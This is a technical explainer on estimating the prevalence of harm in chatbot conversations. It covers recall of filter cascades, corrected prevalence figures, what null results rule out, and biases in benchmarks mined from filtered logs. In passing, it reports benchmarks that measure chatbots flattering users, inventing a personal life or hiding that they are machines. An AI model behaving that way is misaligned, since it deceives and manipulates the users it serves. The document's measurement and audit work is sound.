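So PPI is well worth using to measure what the filter passed, but it is nearly useless for what the filter discarded. Even the 9 percent is optimistic, because the team has to choose the weight from its human labels, and 10,000 random discarded conversations contain about one harmful one. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions can make estimates worse. A team can check whether PPI will help before paying for any labels by using the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which reduce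 to the ordinary ones when the model's predictions are uninformative.

For the discarded conversations, it is better to stratify by the reviewer's flag, so that people read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. Plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) wastes human effort here because it samples uniformly from all the discarded conversations, so only about 11 of 10,000 human labels would go to flagged ones.

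Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's errors can at most halve the number of true labels required. This limit may not apply to a strong reviewer auditing a cheap filter, but it does apply to one auditing a model as strong as itself.

### When people disagree

All of these methods end with a person's judgement, and people miss things too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations without seeing the automated scores. The annotators agreed on 72, or 90 percent. Most conversations had no defect, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

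One annotator flagged 15 conversations, the other flagged 9, and 8 were in both sets. Zhang and colleagues classed seven of the eight disagreements as real defects that one annotator had missed. If the second annotator's labels had been the reference, the first would have appeared to raise seven false alarms. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, one more than the two annotators found between them. That estimate would not reflect defects that are hard for both people to spot.

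A panel is good at settling slips of this kind, because a reader who missed a defect will usually agree once somebody points it out. Readers should therefore discuss their disagreements before voting, since an immediate majority vote would lose cases that only one of three readers noticed. They will reject some proposed cases after discussion. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems, and 85 held up.

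Panels of people also carry more independent information than panels of models. Kohli's nine models provided the equivalent of 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three datasets, while human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure. But people who learned the task from the same guidelines can share blind spots, and a panel without a native speaker or a relevant specialist may unanimously miss harm that such a person would see at once.

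Other disagreements persist even when everyone has noticed the same facts. Two careful readers may differ on whether an assistant that agreed with a user's dubious suspicion about a colleague was being supportive or encouraging a delusion. Collecting more votes will show how opinion divides, but it won't make the definition more precise. The team can add the case to its guidelines as an example, labeled harmful or not harmful, or calculate recall twice, first counting only the cases that every reader considered harmful and then counting those that at least one reader did.

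A recall estimate can also use labels that record how reviewers split. Marchant and Rubinstein's sampling method allows for a labeller who gives different answers for the same record, either through carelessness or because the record is ambiguous. A conversation that three of five reviewers consider harmful then counts as 0.6 of a harmful case. If the filter tends to discard these borderline conversations, its estimated recall will be lower than if only unanimous cases were counted.

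## Reporting how common a harm is, or that no more cases were found

After a search, a team usually wants to report how common the harm is, and the obvious estimate is confirmed cases divided by records searched. In the invented example, this gives 3,600 / 10,000,000, or 0.036 percent, while the true prevalence is 0.05 percent. An ordinary confidence interval, 0.035 to 0.037 percent, makes the error harder to notice because it allows for chance variation in the number of cases found but not for the cases missed.

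Dividing by the 200,000 conversations that the reviewer read gives a worse estimate, 1.8 percent. This is 36 times the true prevalence because the filter chose conversations that looked harmful.

### Correcting the count

If the team has an estimate of overall recall, the correction is

prevalence = confirmed cases / (records searched × recall).

In the invented example this is 3,600 / (10,000,000 × 0.72), or 0.05 percent. If nobody has checked the reviewer's flags, the team should first multiply the number of flags by the reviewer's precision.

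The corrected figure needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about missed cases. Based on the audit of 100,000 discarded conversations, the filter missed an estimated 470 to 1,800 harmful conversations overall. Adding the 4,000 it passed gives 4,470 to 5,800, or a prevalence of 0.045 to 0.058 percent. This interval is much wider than the one around the raw count, but it contains the true value. It still assumes that the reviewer recognised the harm in the audit sample and that the figure of 4,000 is right.

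Improving the reviewer may narrow the interval around a prevalence estimate more than improving the filter. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) simulated a platform where a classifier guides which items are sampled and people label them. Correcting for sampling and reviewer error added more variance than the sampling itself or the classifier. Intervals narrowed steadily as the simulated reviewers recognised more of the harm. The simulations treated the reviewers' error rates as known, which makes the correction look better than it would if those rates had to be estimated.

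A team with no audit can still report its confirmed cases as a minimum. The New York Times (2026) did this with images that the chatbot Grok posted in early January. It used one model to find images containing women and another to pick out the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 percent of the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, instead took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, classed about 65 percent as sexualised, and estimated a total of more than three million such images.

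The gap between the two totals does not measure the recall of the newspaper's models, because the dates differed and the campaign group also counted men and children. The group's random sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. The newspaper's chain of models first selected images of women, so it was not designed to count images of children.

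*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, using a cascade that cut the number of calls to a language model judge by about 97 percent. The paper states that it cannot estimate recall or prevalence without a representative sample of all responses.

### Comparing groups

Suppose the team searches 2,000,000 conversations in each of two languages, and 1,000 are harmful in each. If recall is 0.9 in one language and 0.5 in the other, the team finds 900 cases and 500. The harm appears to be 1.8 times as common in the first language, although the true rates are equal. In general,

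observed ratio = true ratio × ratio of the recalls.

A significance test will not reveal this bias. The difference of 400 cases is more than ten times its standard error, so chance does not explain it, but a difference in recall can. As with overt and subtle cases, the team has to correct each count using the recall for that language. Otherwise, it can even be wrong about which language has the higher rate of harm. If the harm were one and a half times as common in the second language, the search would find 750 cases there, still fewer than the 900 in the first.

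When nobody has measured recall by group, the team can still calculate how much recall would have to differ to explain a gap in harm rates between groups. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8 percent of Claude.ai conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Their screener was supposed to drop purely technical conversations, so it may well have dropped a larger share of the harmful conversations about software. But to produce the whole gap, its recall for software would have to be less than an eighth of its recall for relationships. That seems unlikely for a screener that kept 88 percent of moderate and severe cases in its test, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

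### When a change of filter looks like a trend

The audit of a mental health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* covered 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. In September, one positive judgement was enough to flag a conversation. The clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms, so the researchers required three positive judgements in December. Flagged conversations fell 61 percent, from 576 to 224, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the threshold changed.

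The published counts are detailed enough to apply the December threshold to the September data. Of the conversations flagged in September, 318 had only one or two positive judgements, and the other 258 would still have been flagged. The December count of 224 is 13 percent lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A better filter can make a harm appear to have become more common. If the team in the invented example switched to a filter with a recall of 0.90 instead of 0.80, and the reviewer stayed equally good, it would confirm 4,050 cases instead of 3,600, an apparent rise of 12.5 percent.

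Changing the reviewer can have a larger effect, because models differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found that they wrongly flagged 3 to 90 percent of harmless conversations, depending on the model. The rate was 23 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even switching from one to the other, within the same company's models, could be mistaken for a safety improvement.

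If the company still has the old records, the cleanest remedy is to run the new version over them. Otherwise, the team can run both versions side by side for a few weeks and publish both figures.

Running one version of a classifier over all the records does not remove every false trend. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate and severe potential for harm became more common. A change of classifier cannot explain the rise, but a change in who leaves feedback might. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study used conversations on which users had left feedback, and the people who do so may have changed. The content of the feedback may also have changed. As models improve, for example, users may complain less about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation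 make up more of the feedback. A shift towards riskier topics was not the whole explanation, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics, but Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any single cause.

### A daily measurement at Pinterest

Importance sampling, which uses a filter's score to guide a random draw, can also measure prevalence directly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest has done this daily for more than a year.

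They measure the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. A forbidden image that nobody sees adds nothing, and one with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant),

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection, and items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. A language model then labels each item drawn, without using the score.

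Dividing each item's views by its chance of selection corrects for the steering. The views cancel, so each draw counts as roughly 1 divided by its score. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 20 violating items, each with a score of 0.8, and 980 harmless ones, each with a score of 0.2. The violating items count as 20 / 0.8, or 25, and the harmless ones as 980 / 0.2, or 4,900. The estimated violating share is therefore 25 / 4,925, or about 0.5 percent, although 2 percent of the sample breaks the rules.

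A bad score makes this estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 simulated items, of which 0.5 percent were violating, with 10,000 labels per run. Using the score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. When they made the score much worse at separating violating from harmless items, the interval widened by 63 percent, but the estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth on average.

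Relying too heavily on the score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, a fifth of the sample was violating, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate, so the 10,000 labels were only about as informative as 100.

In production, the score increased the violating share of the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5 percent. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare these violations are or check the estimates against other evidence.

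The weights correct only for how the system chose the items, so the estimate can still be wrong if the labels are wrong. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the labelling model has to do well enough on examples labelled by policy experts, and its prevalence estimate has to be close to one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. The system draws that part with the same probabilities, so the error rates apply to views and not just to a convenient set of test items.

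Pinterest normally reports the prevalence without correcting for label errors. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. If a weekly change sets off an alert, the system relabels the same items and experts examine the violating items that most influence the estimate before anyone treats the change as real.

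These checks matter most when the labelling model changes. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below a single human reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it. The human reviewer's recall is confidential, but if it were 0.80, the system would find 27 percent more true violations after a switch from Claude to Gemini, which is more than four times the change it is meant to detect.

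### What "we found no other cases" rules out

Suppose the team learns of one serious incident, runs its cascade to look for others like it, and finds none. If K others exist and the search finds each one with probability 0.72, independently of the rest, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.72)ᴷ = 0.28ᴷ.

The chance of finding no further cases is 28 percent if one exists, 8 percent if two exist and 2 percent if three exist. At the usual 5 percent level, the result is therefore compatible with up to two further cases.

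The same result is compatible with many more subtle cases. The filter passes a fifth of them, and if the reviewer recognises 90 percent of those that pass, the search finds each subtle case with probability 0.18. If the reviewer recognises only 14 percent of those that pass, as in the discussion of shared misses, the probability is 0.028.

| Chance of finding each case | Largest number of further cases still plausible |
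| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.72 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.18 | 15 |
| 0.028 | 105 |

When recall is low, the limit is close to 3 divided by recall. The probability that the team has found everything also depends on how likely further cases were before the search, so it can't be read from the limit alone. If the team thought there was an even chance of one more case or none, finding nothing would lower the chance of one more case to 22 percent with a recall of 0.72, but only to 45 percent with a recall of 0.18.

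All of this assumes that the search finds or misses each case independently. Real cases often come in groups, such as one user's repeated requests or many runs of the same badly configured test. If 100 subtle conversations share the same wording, the filter may send all of them to review or none. The chance of finding nothing is then 82 percent whether there are 15 such conversations or 100, so a null result is very weak evidence that there are few. Repeating the search with the same filter does not help, because the filter will miss the same conversations.

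The overall recall of 0.72 also applies only if any further cases have the usual mix of overt and subtle harm. A team looking for repeats of a subtle incident should use the recall for subtle cases. Nobody has published a recall to use in the formula for Anthropic's wider transcript search, which found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Random samples can produce misleading null results too. The random sample of 600 conversations in *Beyond Simulations* included no failure to provide crisis resources, but only six of the conversations involved suicide risk or self-harm. With no failures in six, the failure rate among such conversations could still be as high as 46 percent. The search with the language model judge had found three failures among the 20,000 conversations from which the sample came. A random sample of 600 would miss all three about 91 percent of the time.

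If the chance that a search would detect a case is unknown, finding none sets no upper limit on how common the harm is. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had adopted value judgements from Claude that were not really their own, and found none. They had no real examples to test the classifier on, and it could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. They write that the result "should not be interpreted as evidence of absence".

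### What a report should state

A reader can judge a prevalence figure or a null result if the report gives the following.

1. The records searched: how many, from which sources and dates, what the unit is, and what the team left out.
2. The pass rate of each stage.
3. The audit design: how many discarded and rejected records people or models labelled, how the team chose them, and what they found.
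4. The estimated recall of the whole search, with an interval.
5. Recall for each important type of harm and each language, with the number of cases behind it.
6. The source of the reference label, and how often that source is wrong.
7. Every change of filter, reviewer, prompt, threshold or definition during the period, with results from both versions where possible.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports much of what a reader needs to know about its audit. In a sample of 4,800 conversations that a language model had labeled non-toxic, the audit found four toxic ones, or 0.083 percent, with an interval of 0.023 to 0.213 percent. The paper also describes the missed cases, three of which involved a disagreement in tone over an issue or code change that was closed without resolution.

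However, it calls the 0.083 percent, which is an elusion rate, a false-negative rate. A reader could take that to mean that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000 toxic conversations. Judging by the published figures, the model flagged about 780 of the 122,883 audited conversations as toxic, roughly 750 of them correctly, and missed about 100. Its recall on this set was therefore about 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 0.96.

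The Claude.ai study by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) show how much practice varies in reports on chatbot use. The OpenAI report estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

| What the report should state | Sharma and colleagues | OpenAI |
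| --- | --- | --- |
| Records searched | 1,499,397 random conversations from one week | Not given |
| Pass rate | 7.35% | Not given |
| Audit design | 5,000 conversations with user feedback, all rated by the reviewer | Not given |
| Recall with interval | 0.88 for the screener, no interval; none for the whole search | Not given |
| Recall by type | By problem and severity, not by language | Not given |
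| Reference label | Opus 4.5 for the screener; one person for Opus 4.5 | Definitions reviewed by clinicians; labeller not stated |
| Changes over time | Same classifiers for every month | Warns that later figures may not be comparable |

Sharma and colleagues disclose enough for a reader to find the weak points in their prevalence estimates. Their intervals cover only sampling error. For the most common severe pattern, at 0.076 percent, such an interval runs from about 0.072 to 0.080 percent. In the feedback data, the screener missed 12 percent of moderate and severe cases overall. If it missed the same share of cases of this pattern, the corrected prevalence would be 0.086 percent, which is above the interval.

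False alarms could matter even more. If Opus wrongly gave this severe rating to 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations it rated, those errors would account for about 1,100 of the roughly 1,140 cases. A human check of 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates, so "roughly one in a thousand" is a safer reading than 0.076 percent.

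OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods mature. It does not say whether it corrected the published figures for false positives or missed cases. If it did not, and its precision were 0.5 and its recall 0.8, the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania would be about 0.04 percent. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, it would be about 0.13 percent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two estimates differ by more than 600,000 people.

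The reported rate also depends on the unit, because the same signs appear in only 0.01 percent of messages. OpenAI also reports that undesired responses in mental health conversations fell by 65 percent from the August 2025 version of GPT-5. It does not state whether it used the same detector and grader for both versions, so a reader cannot tell how much of the fall came from the model.

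## Building a benchmark or training set from filtered data

A team that has paid for 3,600 confirmed harmful conversations will want to reuse them, perhaps to test detectors, train a new filter, or publish them for other researchers. A dataset built this way, called a mined set, contains only the harm that the first-stage filter passed and the reviewer recognised. The filter's selection bias affects the results of anyone who later uses the set, even if they have never heard of the filter.

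### How a mined set can reverse a ranking

In the invented example, if the reviewer recognises 90 percent of each kind of harm, the confirmed cases are 3,420 overt conversations and 180 subtle ones. Suppose the team uses these cases to choose between two new detectors. Detector A finds 95 percent of overt cases and 20 percent of subtle ones, while Detector B finds 88 percent of overt cases and 70 percent of subtle ones.

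| Invented example | Overt | Subtle | Recall of A | Recall of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mined set | 95% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| All harmful conversations | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The team would pick A, although B finds more of the harm that exists. A significance test would also favor A, because with 3,600 cases the gap between the two scores is more than five times its standard error. A scores higher on any set in which subtle cases make up less than about 12 percent.

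A has the same recall as the original filter on each kind of harm. If A were the original filter, it would score 1.00 on the mined set, because the set contains only cases that the filter selected. A retrained version of the filter, or another model that makes similar mistakes, would get part of this advantage.

### Datasets built from keyword searches

Researchers studying abusive language ran into this problem years ago. Random samples of social media posts contain little abuse, so they searched for it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined how this affected six widely used datasets. For three, the collectors started with a random sample and boosted the share of abuse, for instance by adding posts from users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, they looked for topics that attract abuse.

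The abusive posts found by the topic searches were less often overt. Between 33 and 51 percent contained an abusive word, compared with 65 to 77 percent in the boosted random samples. A filter can therefore overrepresent or underrepresent overt abuse, depending on what it selects for.

The topic searches did more harm by letting classifiers rely on topic words instead of signs of abuse. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 Twitter dataset, for example, included many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 percent of them as abusive, although at most 5 percent were. A single account had also written 99 percent of the racist tweets in the dataset, so a classifier could do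 well by learning one person's style.

Testing on held-back tweets from the same dataset does not expose these shortcuts, because they work there too. The classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 on its own dataset, but only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets. Removing 25 topic words, a tiny part of the vocabulary, lowered its score on its own dataset to 74.7. A team without a second dataset can still list the words most strongly associated with the harmful label. If most of them have nothing to do with harm, the classifier is probably learning the search terms.

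Some of the drop between datasets may have come from differences in the source of the texts, which included Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, rather than from how people searched. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) separated the two explanations by applying both random and topic-based sampling to the same source. On Wikipedia discussions, the F1 score for abusive posts was 0.66 with random samples and 0.52 with samples chosen by topic words such as "immigration". On comments from the Civil Comments platform, the scores were 0.34 and 0.29. Topic sampling lowered the score on both sources, but changing the source had a larger effect. The choice of topic also mattered. A sample of comments that mentioned "Trump" scored 0.39, higher than the random sample.

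### Testing on a random day of posts

Testing the same detectors on a random sample is the most direct way to find out how much the selection of a benchmark's data matters. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7 percent were hateful.

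Average precision summarises how well a detector ranks hateful posts above all others. Its mean was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences, 40 percent on older academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. Detector performance differs less than these numbers suggest, because average precision falls as hate gets rarer even if the detector is equally good. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score about 0.7 percent on the random sample and 50 percent on a set that was half hateful.

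Comparing detectors on the same dataset avoids this problem. The comparison was between Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity, and the best open-source model for each language. The better performer changed in four of the eight languages.

| Average precision | Perspective, academic sets | Open-source model, academic sets | Perspective, random tweets | Open-source model, random tweets |
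| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 25.8% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 90.2% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 54.9% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |

The Turkish and Spanish gaps on the academic sets are small, and the random samples contain few hateful tweets (about 60 in Indonesian). The open-source models may also have been trained on some of the academic data. Even so, someone choosing an Indonesian detector by the academic scores would have picked one that did much worse on ordinary tweets.

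Part of the explanation is that academic datasets contain a different mix of hate from the random tweets. Political hate was more common in the random tweets for two-thirds of the languages and countries, and detectors missed it disproportionately often. Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled real-world targets (a correlation of 0.76), but found no significant link with the number of labelled examples. The right mix of cases may therefore help a training set more than additional cases of the usual kind.

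Detectors also tended to miss hateful tweets on which the three labellers disagreed. Many dataset builders remove such items as unclear. Tuzhykov, for example, excluded a small number of cases (22) from SITO as ambiguous. A benchmark without ambiguous cases will usually make detectors look better than they are, though there are good reasons to want clean labels.

### Benchmarks mined from chat logs

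Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat*, an early safety benchmark, from messages people typed to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. To save work, they first scored the messages with Perspective and labelled those below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading them, including 4,668 of the first 7,599. In a trial, the cutoff missed one of 48 toxic messages, which they considered acceptable. But they had chosen the cutoff using that same trial, and one miss in 48 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 11 percent.

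Lin and colleagues scored detectors only on the messages that people had labelled. Perspective would have perfect recall on the first batch at a threshold of 0.037, because that threshold was used to select those messages. They instead tested it at the recommended threshold of 0.7, where it caught 2.7 percent of the toxic messages. Perspective therefore gained little from having chosen the messages. The selection still favours any detector that misses the same toxic messages as Perspective, because those messages are not in the test.

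Newer benchmarks use longer cascades. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched WildChat for messages that lead chatbots to encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users, inventing a personal life or not disclosing that they are machines. The search covered the opening message of each conversation and ChatGPT's reply.

| Step in building EUDAIMONIA | Messages left |
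| --- | --- |
| Public WildChat | about 3,200,000 |
| English only, duplicates removed | 1,442,077 |
| Casual conversation, according to Qwen3-VL-8B | 560,969 |
| Reply breaks a rule, according to Qwen3-VL-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 in turn | 1,047 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 368 |
| Manual check | 322 |

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public release omits 1.54 million toxic conversations, so the starting data was already filtered.

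Huang and colleagues recognised that a set chosen from ChatGPT's failures could be unfair to ChatGPT, so they had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answer each message and added a check for every rule that any of the three broke. This made the checks fairer and raised their number from 368 to 960, but it did not change which messages are in the set. A message was included only if ChatGPT's original reply had failed, so real messages that only Gemini or Claude would fail on were left out.

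Claude Opus 4.6 was both the last filter and the judge that scored the models. The ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring instead. This is good evidence that the scoring is sound, but it doesn't test the choice of messages, because all three judges scored the same selection. The cascade also determined what the benchmark covers. One rule forbids a chatbot from suggesting a new channel, such as a phone call, when nobody asked for one. Huang and colleagues dropped this rule because the filters found no violations. ChatGPT may never have broken it in an opening reply, or the filters may have missed the cases where it did.

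They then added 647 messages that language models had rewritten from near misses. About 48 percent of the real messages are casual small talk, while about 46 percent of the rewritten ones concern personal development. Some models do much better on one of these two groups than on the other.

| Share of checks failed | Real messages | Rewritten messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 35.6% |
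| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.8% | 28.1% |

On the real messages, the two GPT models fail slightly fewer checks on average than the two Claude models (about 33 percent against 35), a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the rewritten messages, both Claude models do clearly better than both GPT models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rule about disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, which the rewritten messages test more severely and GPT models break more often. The rewritten messages supply 69 percent of all checks, so they largely determine how these four models rank overall. Across all 26 models, results on the two sets are strongly correlated (0.92), and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra have the lowest failure rates on both.

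The harmless items in a mined set are unusual too. *AICompanionBench* began with 43,851 excerpts of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Three language models screened all the excerpts, and three more screened the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had labeled unsafe. The benchmark draws on the 1,595 excerpts that exactly four of the six models labeled unsafe and a sample of 700 that five or six labeled unsafe, so even its harmless excerpts were labeled unsafe by at least four models.

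A human labeller later judged 465 of these excerpts harmless. Several models had already wrongly flagged each one, so the false-alarm rates of 3 to 90 percent in *AICompanionBench* apply to misleading conversations rather than ordinary ones. The six screening models were also among the 20 that the benchmark tested, and selecting excerpts by their votes should inflate both recall and false-alarm rates for those six. The size of this effect is unclear because the published rates do not quite fit the stated selection rule. The labeller also revised the labels after seeing the most common answer of the 20 models, which probably moved the labels towards the models' answers.

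Nearly half of the *AICompanionBench* excerpts are about sexual behaviour, which the paper attributes to natural prevalence. But the proportions also depend on what people choose to post, what the screening models flag and how many excerpts came from each group of votes.

Some datasets exclude a kind of harm before anyone reads a record. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a set of harmful Reddit dialogues limited to those with an average Perspective score of at least 0.6. A politely worded scam would probably score too low, as would a long, friendly exchange with one dangerous reply. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), researchers collected 14,727 questions about security and privacy from WildChat after removing conversations flagged as toxic, prompts of more than 7,000 characters and prompts that opened with known jailbreak phrases. The collection suits a study of what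 ordinary users ask, but it would be far too easy as a test of how chatbots handle attackers.

### Counting unread records as harmless

People who evaluate search engines have long faced a similar problem. A test collection can hold a million documents, too many for people to judge for every query. The organisers therefore pool the top results from all the systems, have people judge the pool, and count every other document as irrelevant. If a later system finds relevant documents outside the pool, they count as errors. *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* (Buckley et al., 2007) found that in large collections the pool can fill up with documents that contain the words of the query, which puts systems that search in other ways at a disadvantage.

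The same thing happens if the team in the invented example publishes all 10,000,000 conversations with 3,600 labelled harmful and the rest labelled harmless. Detector B finds 4,220 of the 5,000 truly harmful conversations. If B's detections are independent of the filter's and the reviewer's within each kind of harm, about 3,140 of those conversations are labelled harmful. The other 1,080 count as false alarms, so B's measured precision would be 0.74 even if it never flagged a harmless conversation. Only 400 of the harmful conversations that the original filter passes to the reviewer would count as false alarms for that filter.

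Lin and colleagues randomly split all of ToxicChat into training and test halves, including the messages that nobody had read. A model trained on this data therefore learns to treat toxic messages that Perspective missed as harmless. Labelling unread messages "not reviewed" would let each user decide whether to leave them out.

### Keeping only the items that defeat a model

Some benchmark builders do the opposite and keep only the items that a particular model gets wrong. This keeps the benchmark from being too easy, but it penalises the chosen model. In the invented example, detector A misses 200 overt conversations and 800 subtle ones, while detector B misses 480 overt and 300 subtle. If their misses are unrelated within each kind, a benchmark of A's misses gives A a score of zero and B about 0.74, and a benchmark of B's misses gives B zero and A about 0.66. Either detector can therefore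 score zero, although A's true recall is 0.80 and B's is 0.84. A test set made from a live monitor's past misses has the same bias against that monitor.

A model whose answers vary between attempts will score above zero when the team retests it on items it failed before. If it fails each of those items half the time, it will pass about half of them on the retest. That can look like progress even if the model has not changed.

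EUDAIMONIA has a mild version of this bias. It kept a rewritten message only if the reply from a randomly chosen model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4) broke the intended rule. This makes those three models look somewhat worse than models not used in the selection, so some of the improvement from GPT-4o to its successors may come from the selection method. The method cannot explain the largest improvement in the study, from 67.3 percent of checks failed by Grok 3 to 13.8 percent by Grok 4.7, because no Grok model was used to select the messages.

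### When an enriched set is the right choice

Sets that contain much more harm than ordinary traffic, or much harder cases, are good for comparing designs and finding weaknesses, so not every benchmark should be a random sample. A team that wants to know whether a new version of its filter has become worse at spotting veiled threats will learn more from 200 veiled threats than from a million random conversations. Random samples can also require a lot of labeling to find a few harmful examples. *HateDay* needed three people to read each of 240,000 tweets, and its Kenyan sample still contained only 31 hateful ones.

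Scores on a benchmark built from filtered data are misleading when people read them as estimates for real traffic. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) avoids this problem by stating that its rates are "not estimates of production prevalence". Its benchmark of 1,250 human-labelled conversations has a deliberately high share of harmful conversations and was built to compare ways of filtering and rewriting a chatbot's answers.

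Precision transfers worst from a benchmark to real traffic. On SITO's English social-engineering cases, about half of which were harmful, Tuteliq Detect had a precision of 95.7 percent. It caught 92.5 percent of the harmful cases and flagged 4.3 percent of the harmless ones. If those two rates held on traffic where 1 percent of messages were harmful, precision would be about 18 percent. At the prevalence in the invented example, precision would be about 1 percent. The true figure could be higher because SITO's harmless cases are deliberately difficult, but it can't be determined from a balanced test set.

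Reporting recall separately for each kind of harm is more useful to readers with different traffic than reporting a single overall figure. If the team reports that detector A has a recall of 0.95 on one kind of harm and 0.20 on another, and that detector B has 0.88 and 0.70, a reader whose traffic contains a different mix of the two can work out which detector suits it.

### Reducing the bias in a mined set

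The easiest remedy is to record how each case was selected. The team should store the version of each filter, the score it gave, the threshold, and the inclusion probability at any step that involved random selection. *AICompanionBench* took every excerpt with four votes but only a sample of those with five or six. Anyone correcting for this needs to know what fraction was sampled.

The next remedy is to add a random slice to the benchmark, chosen without any filter. Where harm is common, this slice can be the whole test set. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) drew 2,000 conversations at random from the gaming platform's chat and had two people label them. Of the 1,967 in English, 287 were unsafe. Harm is rarer in the invented example, where 2,000 random conversations would contain about one harmful case, so the team should reuse its audit of 100,000 discarded conversations,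 which found 10 harmful ones.

Each of those 10 cases stands for 98 others. A detector's overall recall is then

(4,000 × recall on passed cases + 1,000 × recall on discarded cases) / 5,000,

where 4,000 is the number of harmful conversations that the filter passed and 1,000 is roughly the number it discarded. Detector A finds 91 percent of the passed cases and 35 percent of the discarded ones, which gives 0.80. Detector B finds 87 and 74 percent, which gives 0.84. With only 10 discarded cases, the standard error of the gap would be about as large as the gap itself. The slice would warn the team not to trust the mined ranking, but it would take many more cases to establish the right one.

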